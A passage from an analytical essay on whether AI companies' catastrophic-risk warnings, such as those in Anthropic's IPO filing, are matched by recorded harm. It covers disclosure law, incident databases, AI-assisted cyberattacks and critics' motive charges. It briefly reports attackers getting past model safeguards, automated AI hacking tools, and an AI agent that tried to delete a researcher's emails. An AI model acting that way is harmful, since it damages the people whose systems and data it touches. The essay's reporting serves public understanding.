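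Amodei may exaggerate in his essays, or the lawyers may have softened what the company believes. It is impossible to tell which from the filing, because a vague warning meets most of the legal need and is safer than a number that a court might later examine. Mowshowitz's criticism applies mainly to loss of control; on weapons and cyberattacks, Anthropic told investors roughly what it had told everyone else.

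Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, is more concerned with who the warning is for. Anthropic counts harms in the prospectus only as they might become costs to the company. This makes a prospectus a particularly poor guide to catastrophic misuse, because most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering the harm the company's products could do to everyone else.

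### How rare such warnings are

Most large companies disclose far less about AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 companies, including every company's annual report. The sample consisted of the 100 largest companies in the world by market value in December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model identified passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% interval from 54% to 70%.

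The study treats weapons and cyberattacks as a single category, which was among the five risks that accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements. But the researchers counted any statement that a risk exists or is relevant, which would include a bank's concern that criminals might use AI against it. Anthropic's warning is of a much rarer kind because it concerns the company's own product. Almost no company acknowledged dangerous capabilities, competition at the expense of safety, or the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, all of which Anthropic raises in its prospectus. Even among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

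The sample includes only companies that were already publicly traded, so it omits Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers caution that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one without managing it. Still, the silence of so many companies shows that fear of lawsuits does not make every company disclose every risk. But US liability rules do not apply to all of these companies, and few of them sell a product whose misuse could ruin them.

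### What investors did

On November 2, the day Anthropic amended the filing to add its third-quarter results, the Wall Street Journal reported that some institutional investors were pressing for a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.6 trillion instead of $2 trillion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* lists their reasons as choppy markets, their existing exposure to AI, political opposition to data centres, and doubts about when large technology companies would profit from AI, and does not include catastrophic risk among them.

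On November 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that it expected to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. In that day's amendment, it also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares closed 17% higher at $97.17, although the main US indexes fell by more than 2% (Gulf News, *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*).

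The strong demand does not show that investors disbelieved the warnings. As thezvi points out, if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and bonds perform identically, so nobody gains by pricing in extinction. Investors would care about a smaller disaster that ruined the company, but even a 5% chance of losing everything lowers a share's fair price by only about 5%, and the valuations under discussion differed by far more than that.

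On the day of the listing, Amodei made a firmer commitment than Anthropic had made in the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported him saying that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to "business or political pressure". Buyers in the offering cannot use section 11 to sue over this promise, because he made it after the company had sold the shares. The general anti-fraud rule covers what executives of listed companies say, but courts often find such broad promises too vague to mislead anyone.

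### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53 comes closer to regulating the warnings themselves. Since January 2026, it has banned developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban applies to blog posts and system cards as well as share filings, and as worded it covers exaggeration as well as concealment.

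| | Section 11 of the Securities Act | SB 53's false-statement rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bring a case | People who bought the shares | California's attorney general |
| Does an honest mistake break the rule? | It can, if a statement of fact was false | No, if the statement was also reasonable |
| Most the company can pay | Buyers' losses, up to the offering price | $1 million per violation |
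| Does it deter exaggerated warnings? | Hardly, since buyers lose nothing | In principle |

SB 53 exempts honest and reasonable statements, so a company's liability for a false warning would depend mainly on whether it believed the warning. A company that warned in good faith on the basis of weak but reasonable tests would be protected even if its model turned out to be harmless. To prove that a company knew its warning was false, the attorney general would need internal evidence of what it believed, and a statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger is especially hard to show to be false.

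The attorney general is not known to have brought a case under the rule, so nobody can yet tell how strictly courts would apply it. The rule may also change before a court applies it. Anthropic supported SB 53, but according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* it has since shared with Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state AI law.

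## Stated risk and recorded harm: how large the gap is and what it shows

By early December 2026, no publicly known event had met California's definition of a catastrophe involving AI. Criminals and governments use AI in cyberattacks, as Anthropic told its investors, and hackers who made some use of an AI tool had stolen billions of dollars. But most recorded harm has been fraud, stolen data and interrupted services, while the developers' warnings extend to mass deaths and severe damage to whole economies.

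### The nearest candidates

Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts as catastrophic only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight and the attack either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage.

The largest loss came on October 29, 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. According to Binance's account, summarised in *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026), the hackers posed as employers in September and got an engineer to download malicious code. In October they used his computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take over the machines of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korean hackers and that other companies froze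 or intercepted about $2.85 billion, so about $3.5 billion was not stopped.

The $6.3 bn Binance theft passes California's financial threshold if theft counts as property damage. It fails the other condition, because people planned and directed the operation for months. The AI tool also may not have mattered much. A security executive quoted in Yaffe-Bellany and Volz's *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era* said that North Korea had hackers who "could have done this pre-A.I." The loss is also small by the standard OpenAI used in 2023, which defined catastrophe as starting at hundreds of billions of dollars.

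Other attacks were more automated but did much less damage. On November 13 the FBI warned that criminals were using ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program that connects existing AI models to hacking tools. The operator names a target and the software works out how to break in. Enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek article based on a Washington Post report, says attackers using ARTEX stole the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Other hackers broke into a cloud backup provider and tried to use its connections to enter more than 2,250 of its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. These attacks came closer than the Binance theft to meeting SB 53's condition on human oversight.

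Britain's most prominent case was an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November. The department took some benefit and pension services offline for more than 48 hours but kept paying people as normal, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, so there is no comparable list of candidates for biological weapons. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing with contributors from many countries, describes "limited real-world exposure" to catastrophic risks and relies mainly on model tests and expert opinion. The deaths and injuries that have been linked to AI include cases of ordinary violence. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists a 2025 mass shooting in Florida that ChatGPT allegedly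 helped to plan, and a stabbing that injured three pupils at a Finnish school.

### What the official assessments conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI and has the support of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI, but could not establish whether AI had made cyberattacks more common or more severe overall. AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes. It seems to have contributed less to the theft of data and passwords, although some thieves would probably not have attempted their attacks without it. Nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish.

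The review came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. More recent assessments are more worried in tone but similar in substance. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some interrupted services or gave the attackers a foothold for later. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited known kinds of weakness, and the tools did not let the attackers do anything that ordinary attackers could not already do.

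The FBI's 2025 internet crime report was the first to count AI separately, and it attributed $893 million in losses to it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. PPC Land reported that 22,364 of about a million complaints referred to AI, with an average loss of about $40,000, and that they accounted for about 4% of the $20.9 billion victims reported losing. The AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI that year therefore total less than SB 53's threshold for a single incident.

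### What the databases count

The figures journalists quote most often come from two collections of AI incidents. One is a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gathers news articles automatically. The other is the AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports by hand. Booth (2026), in TIME, calls the database a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. RockCyber, a security company's blog, gives the database's totals as published in Stanford's AI Index.

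| What is in the count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News-reported incidents and hazards (OECD) | About 2,700 | About 4,600 | Over 4,600 by the end of August |
| Events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm (AI Incident Database) | 233 | 362 | No annual total yet |
| US complaints of internet crime that refer to AI (FBI) | Not counted | 22,364 | No annual total yet |

Very few of these entries concern the dangers that system cards warn about. Atherton (2026), the editor of the AI Incident Database, sorted the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 into ten groups in *AI Incident Roundup*. The largest were scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political manipulation, with 25. None is specifically for biological or chemical weapons. Eleven entries fall under AI agents and cybersecurity, including a ransomware attack run by a language model, an extortion attempt against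 a company's cloud systems, and an AI agent that tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails. An entry in another group describes a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona.

### How the counts exaggerate

The OECD's monitor lists about 18,500 events, including both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. In December 2026 it listed a Swiss regulator's warning about AI-driven cyberattacks on the financial sector. A new warning can therefore add to the total, which makes the total partly circular as evidence for warnings. The list also includes a court order in a copyright case against Meta.

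A rising total may only mean that journalists are writing more about AI. According to the monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The World Internet Conference, which also prints the OECD figures, similarly cautions that changes in news coverage and in how the monitor collects reports can both change the total.

Human editors also introduce distortions. Atherton added a large group of election deepfakes from Kosovo after deciding to search the local press there, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Comparisons over time are just as easy to get wrong. For February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed five entries under cybersecurity and malicious use, and seven in a separate group on the failures of agents and software workflows. For the next three months, it listed 11 under agents and cybersecurity. Entries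 appear to have doubled if the 11 are compared with the first group alone, but the two earlier groups total 12.

Even the total for a single year is unsettled. TechRound (2026) reports 346 incidents for 2025 from the same database, 16 fewer than the AI Index, probably because editors kept adding older events.

It is also unclear what counts as an AI attack. The term could cover both a fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in an email and a gang whose AI agents break into a network without human help. The FBI's category covers complaints that refer to AI, but such a reference does not establish that the crime depended on it. In the British case, Prime Minister Andy Burnham inferred the use of AI tools from the "speed and nature of the activity", and IBTimes UK cautioned that this was not a completed forensic finding. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because automated attacks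 were already fast before language models existed.

### How they understate

Victims can usually see what an attacker did to their systems, but not whether the attacker used AI. On October 30, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence of AI use in the theft. Four days later, Binance disclosed that the hackers had used its AI tool. Without that disclosure, the theft would have been recorded as one that didn't involve AI.

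Developers cannot see attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. The FBI confirmed the use of AI in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion that people lost to investment scams, and it acknowledges that its figure may be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that governments often classify data on biological weapons, particularly when it concerns other states.

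Some damage from AI-discovered flaws involves no attacker, so a count of misuse omits it. US officials linked several outages in November, including ones at Microsoft and in American air traffic systems, to the rush to install software updates. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian article based on a Financial Times report, describes this as a side effect of finding flaws so quickly.

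These gaps matter less for catastrophes than for small attacks. An event that killed dozens of people or destroyed a billion dollars of property would rarely go unnoticed, though investigators might miss AI's part in it, or at first mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one. The absence of a known catastrophe is therefore more reliable than any of the totals in the table.

### What three quiet years can rule out

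Developers have been publishing safety frameworks for a little over three years. If catastrophes happen at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So after *T* years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*T*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For three years, the bound is about one catastrophe a year.

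This is a very weak limit. The lack of recorded catastrophes is good evidence against a forecast of several AI-assisted catastrophes a year, but it is little evidence for or against smaller risks.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Chance of three quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 97% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 33% | 30% |
| 50% | 13% |

Suppose that in 2023 someone thought a 50% yearly chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance were equally likely to be right. After three years without a catastrophe, the probability that the 50% figure is right falls from 50% to about 13%. If the two figures were 5% and 0.1% instead, the same three years would lower the probability that the 5% figure is right only to 46%. Bringing the upper bound down to 5% a year would take about 60 years without a catastrophe. Even a 5% yearly risk adds up to a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years.

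The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which favours the sceptics. The models of 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026, and years without a catastrophe from weak models are poor evidence about strong ones. Mythos Preview was announced only eight months before December 2026. For a period that short, the rule of three gives an upper bound of four or five catastrophes a year, which is higher than almost any rate anyone has seriously claimed.

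Developers have rarely claimed that catastrophes would be frequent. Anthropic, for example, described AI-assisted biological attacks as unlikely events with very large consequences. The scarcity of recorded harm therefore counts mainly against readers who took such statements as predictions of imminent disaster.

In November 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater made a bolder forecast, saying it was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economy-disrupting attack within a year. 72news.ru's *Состояние Хуанга выросло на 33 млрд долларов после возвращения в Nvidia* (2026) relays this from Axios. Bridgewater gave a probability and a deadline, which most developers do not, and it loses money if it prepares for the wrong outcome. But even if its estimate is exactly right, a year without such an attack is still more likely than a year with one.

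### Whether safeguards explain the quiet

A developer can always reply that nothing happened because its safeguards worked. Suppose an unprotected model would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe each year, and safeguards prevent three-quarters of the attacks. The remaining risk is 5% a year, so we should expect three years without a catastrophe, just as we would from a harmless model with no safeguards.

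Developers cannot safely repeat what OpenAI did with GPT-2 and remove the safeguards to see whether they have been preventing harm, but the spread of open-weight models will provide part of the answer. Once anyone can download a model as capable as a guarded one from a year or two earlier, safeguards can no longer explain why the harms predicted for the older model have not appeared. A few more years without those harms would then be much stronger evidence against the earlier warning than the years so far.

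Safeguards don't fully explain the gap for cyberattacks, because attackers have already got past them. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a group that used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. The group obtained passwords and planted backdoors, but no bank collapsed. Either the safeguards blocked the most dangerous help, or criminals with such help are still a long way from causing a catastrophe. The restrictions on Mythos and Astra are a separate matter, since few attackers can have had access to those models' full abilities.

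### Can anything count against the warnings?

If years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence against a warning, and safeguards could explain them anyway, a sceptic may fairly ask what would show the warning to be wrong. In September, some analysts made a related complaint in ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), saying that warnings of a society-wide attack by AI are usually vague hypotheticals.

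The usual defence of these warnings is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". TechInformed summarises it as the difficulty of making policy when AI abilities advance faster than scientific evidence of their risks. Like thezvi's defence of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, this argument justifies early precautions but is not evidence that the danger is more likely.

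Readers can test the warnings by looking for smaller changes that should come before a catastrophe. If AI is greatly increasing what attackers can do, they should exploit known flaws sooner, people with less skill should succeed at attacks that used to need experts, and police should be stopping plots in which AI played a real part. If several years passed without any of these, the warnings would be less credible, even though nobody can prove that a catastrophe will never happen.

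### Faster attacks

The evidence for speed is the strongest of the three, though much of it is anecdotal. Besides the NCSC's findings, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes an industry assessment from before Mythos that attackers were developing ways to exploit flaws quickly enough to reduce the time defenders have to patch them. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described an attack in which more than 30 AI agents overwhelmed a company's defences, stole its data and locked its files in 14 minutes, according to Enikos.gr. Big Technology reports that security staff called the autumn's flood of AI-discovered flaws "Black October" because many could not patch them fast enough. The evidence lacks a consistent yearly measure of the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack.

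Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group, tracks cases in which criminals extort money from organisations, with or without AI. Adevărul reports about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 10,000 cases, 41% more than in 2025. But the count had already grown by an average of 36% a year between 2020 and 2025, so most of the rise in 2026 looks like the continuation of an older trend. Charl van der Walt, who leads the company's research, said that none of the cases his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI.

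According to the same article, attackers were not yet using AI mainly to find and exploit software flaws, and phishing remained one of their chief methods. This fits poorly with the warnings about Mythos and Astra, which concern that skill, but it would be expected if the models best at finding flaws have so far stayed mostly with defenders.

### Less skilled attackers

Orange Cyberdefense also counted 33 groups behind the extortion in 2020 and 114 in 2025. Attacks per group rose by only about a third, so most of the growth in attacks came from new groups. This is consistent both with hacking having become easier and with the spread of ready-made criminal tools, which began before AI was very useful.

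Individual cases are more suggestive. Big Technology reports that a 26-year-old allegedly broke into several South Korean banks with Claude Code and a Chinese-developed open-source AI tool. It does not describe his previous experience, so the case does not establish that AI let an unskilled person carry out the attacks. Anthropic's September threat reports do not establish this either, because their most striking lone attackers already had some training. Joshua Saxe, the executive who doubted that the Binance thieves needed AI, nevertheless told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz that many more people can now attempt such thefts.

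So the first two signs are present to some degree. They support the warnings only moderately, because someone who expects AI to increase ordinary crime but not cause a catastrophe would also predict both. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, holds something close to this view. In Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, a Romanian version of the Financial Times report, he describes the situation as less bad than people like to imagine and worse than most realise. He thinks talk of theoretical catastrophes distracts from the crime and state hacking already under way.

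The two views differ over critical infrastructure. Hackers got into the control systems of American water companies in 2026, and others attacked supermarket freezers across Europe, though Antena 3 does not establish that AI played a part in either. If AI-assisted attackers start causing lasting physical damage, Lee's distinction between real crime and theoretical catastrophe will be harder to keep. In November the NCSC made a forecast that comes close to testing this, calling it highly likely that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028.

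### Stopped plots, and the problem with biology

There is least to report on foiled plots. Big Technology cites the bird-flu researcher in Anthropic's September report, whom Anthropic did not accuse of planning any harm. Police and intelligence services may be keeping real plots secret, in which case outsiders cannot use foiled plots to judge the risk.

The method works much less well for biological weapons. Criminals carry out thousands of cyberattacks a year, and observers can track how fast the attacks are, who is behind them and how much damage they do. Biological attacks are too rare to show a trend, so the first clear sign of AI's help could be a successful attack. Laboratory trials such as the 2025 one with novices can partly make up for this, because they directly test one of the expected changes, which is that beginners can complete work that normally takes training.

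## The charge that the warnings serve hidden motives

People who distrust the warnings often argue less about the models than about why a company would call its own product dangerous. Critics have suggested four main motives: to make the product look powerful, to bring about rules that shut out competitors, to distract from present harm, and to make a frightened public turn to the companies for protection. Most of these critics have human extinction or loss of control in mind, but some apply the same reasoning to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each motive would lead companies to act in certain ways, which readers can compare with what the companies have done.

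### Danger as advertising

AI companies need enormous sums from investors for an unproven business, so they have to convince people that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that nothing sounds more powerful than a threat to the whole species, and that a system able to end civilisation "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". This claim is about the warnings' effect, so it could be true even if everyone who issues them is sincere.

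In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had filed preliminary papers for share offerings, and both suggested ways to slow the whole industry. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, Gary Marcus said the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address a public backlash against AI.

Newport, a computer scientist, argues in *Dear AI Companies* that if companies believe their products might cause widespread harm, the only moral course is to stop and to try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are making money from the anxiety of millions. He compares them to a carmaker that announces its trucks may burst into flames but keeps selling them because its rivals are less careful.

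A reader commented on Newport's post that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and carried on. A company can therefore believe in a danger and still sell the product. It may also believe that less careful rivals would build the technology anyway. That belief is convenient and may be mistaken, but a company that holds it is not lying about the danger.

If the warnings were mainly advertising, companies would warn most when they needed money. The statements of June 2026 fit this pattern, but earlier ones don't. Dario Amodei published his most optimistic essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", in October 2024, while Anthropic was raising funds. Sam Altman's language softened as OpenAI grew. In late 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "intelligence age" did not mention extinction. OpenAI's chief revenue officer,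 Denise Dresser, evidently did not think fear sold better. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, she told staff in April 2026 that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time".

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported in March 2026 that bleak warnings could help win over investors and large business customers while putting off consumers. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they were nervous about a movement to ban AI. A company that warns to attract investors therefore risks turning the public against it.

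### Companies that do not warn

Many companies with a large stake in AI have played down its dangers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said the same year that he was "not at all worried" about AI as capable as people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dismissed fears of an AI takeover in 2016, as did Jeff Bezos of Amazon in 2018. All four companies have profited from the AI boom, so their leaders would also have had reason to frighten people if that were a good way to sell AI.

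A defender of the advertising theory can answer that these companies already made large profits from other products, so they had less need to excite investors and more to lose from regulation. On that view, OpenAI and Anthropic warn because they depend on outside money. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, which Google funds, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Mistral, a young French developer that does need investors, has issued no comparable warnings. Leaders' beliefs seem to predict a company's warnings at least as well as its need for cash does.

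### Rules that keep competitors out

David Sacks accepts that some of the dangers are "legitimate things to worry about". In May 2025 he accused Anthropic of publicising the most sensational version of each danger, including biological weapons, and said there was an agenda behind it. By October he was calling this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks approvingly. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis for a body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Yann LeCun had made a similar charge when Anthropic reported the Claude espionage campaign.

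The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* gives the fullest recent version of this charge. It argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with heavy regulation, so new ones would fail early. It also argues that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to closed-model companies such as Anthropic.

If this theory is right, the companies that warn should support strict rules, and those rules should burden their competitors more than themselves.

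| Measure | What it does or would have done | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Set safety standards for developers of the most advanced models | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; the governor vetoed it |
| EU AI Act | Regulates AI across the European Union | OpenAI lobbied to weaken it |
| California SB 53 | Requires developers to disclose safety practices and risks | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI had a subpoena served on a non-profit advocate of the bill |
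| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Require similar transparency | Anthropic supported both |
| An Illinois liability bill | Would shield developers from liability for serious harm they did not cause recklessly or intentionally, if they publish safety reports | OpenAI backed it |

OpenAI's record contradicts the simple form of the charge. Altman has talked about catastrophe for a decade, but his company has resisted most of the rules that such talk might have produced. The Illinois liability bill suggests a different advantage, since a company could receive protection from lawsuits in return for publishing reports about danger. The Platformer columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes this as a company writing rules to limit its own accountability.

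Anthropic fits the theory better because it has repeatedly asked for regulation, but the rules it has asked for would exempt small companies. Its June 2026 proposal would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

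The exemption only partly answers the charge. A company becomes a serious competitor at about the size where the rules start to apply, and compliance would then take a larger share of its income than of Anthropic's. If audits, reports and outside evaluators cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take 4% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. Anthropic also wants a government agency to be able to withdraw dangerous models. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded, so this power might make regulators reluctant to allow powerful open-weight models at all.

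Critics also question who would do the evaluating. The American Conservative points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators to check Anthropic, though METR's most prominent investigation in 2026 was of OpenAI's agents.

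The charge is strongest on international competition. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, notes that Amodei has lobbied officials, testified to Congress and written in the Wall Street Journal for limits on chip exports to China. Those limits directly handicap Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Someone who sincerely feared those rivals would also want the limits, so the lobbying is not evidence for one motive over the other.

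### Distant threats and present harm

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told AFP that "the real danger is not in the future" but already here, in lost jobs, expanded surveillance and growing concentrations of power. On this view, warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from harm that companies are doing now.

Kayser-Bril (2026) presents this charge as a history in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, writes that tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on evidence of harm, while AI companies draw attention to possible future harm. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information in mind. That March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling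 for a moratorium on new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of the executives who signed kept to it. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising voluntary rules. She later pushed to water down much of the act.

This shows that the talk of extinction came before the push for weaker rules, but not that one caused the other. The AI Act that became law in 2024 regulates uses such as hiring and places extra duties on makers of the most capable models. If the companies meant to distract legislators, they still ended up with more obligations. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely and suggests that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

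The distraction charge also fits warnings about extinction, a distant threat, better than it fits some others. Anthropic's threat reports describe break-ins and stolen data, and Amodei's warnings include economic disruption. Experiments have so far found little sign that catastrophic warnings make people care less about present harms. The warnings might still affect what legislators spend their time on, which is harder to test.

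### The companies as protectors

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects that frightening descriptions of AI leave people feeling that only the AI companies can protect them. People who feel this way would be less likely to demand control over the companies and more likely to accept whatever safeguards the companies offer.

Altman made a cruder version of this complaint about Anthropic two weeks after it announced Claude Mythos Preview. He told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that restricting the model while warning about it was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing this to building a bomb and then offering "a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also said that some people in technology use safety to justify keeping AI in few hands, and that OpenAI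 would lean towards wider release.

Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the $100 million was in fact the value of free credits that Anthropic gave its partners. But companies often give a product away before charging for it, so Altman had a point about the warnings' sales value. His own company weakened that point five months later when it limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of vetted testers.

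Amodei does present developers as protectors in some of his writing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place". He has also argued that careful companies should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do. In 2025 he and Huang clashed publicly over Amodei's motives, and Fortune (2025) reported Amodei's vehement denial.

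But a company that wanted to be the public's only protector would not ask for a regulator that could overrule it. Amodei says self-regulation is not enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants officials to be able to block the release, training and even internal use of a model, and he wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for any harm. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. That is hard to reconcile with a draft bill that Anthropic, by thezvi's account, had shared with Congress and that would override parts of state AI law.

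### What the founders said before there was anything to sell

Altman, Musk and Amodei were concerned about the dangers of AI before they had chatbots to sell, so their early statements and work could not have been advertising for them. In early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk was making similar remarks in 2014. Amodei worked on AI risk in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

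These early statements are good evidence that the founders thought AI was dangerous, but they have little to do with misuse. Altman was writing about machines that outcompete humans, and Amodei's 2016 research was mostly about accidents. People who were sincere early on also may not remain so after becoming rich. Altman joked in 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies", which suggests that he saw both the danger and the opportunity from the start.

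### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Better evidence comes from people who give something up to speak. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore gave up a stake in a company that was about to go public at an enormous valuation. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, when they had presumably received their shares. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the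 company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a former employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry. Wilcox is suspicious because a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. But people with a sincere message also hire publicists, and the other shares Coxon lost are harder to reconcile with a hidden motive.

His testimony supports the warnings about misuse only indirectly, because he resigned over systems that do not exist yet. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN the worst current models could do was "maybe hack into something" and perhaps badly damage infrastructure. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but also wrote that "the risk from present models is low" (NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* prints his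 reply). Both men appear to mean what they say, but neither was claiming that a terrorist could cause a catastrophe with the models of 2026.

### Amodei's call to slow down

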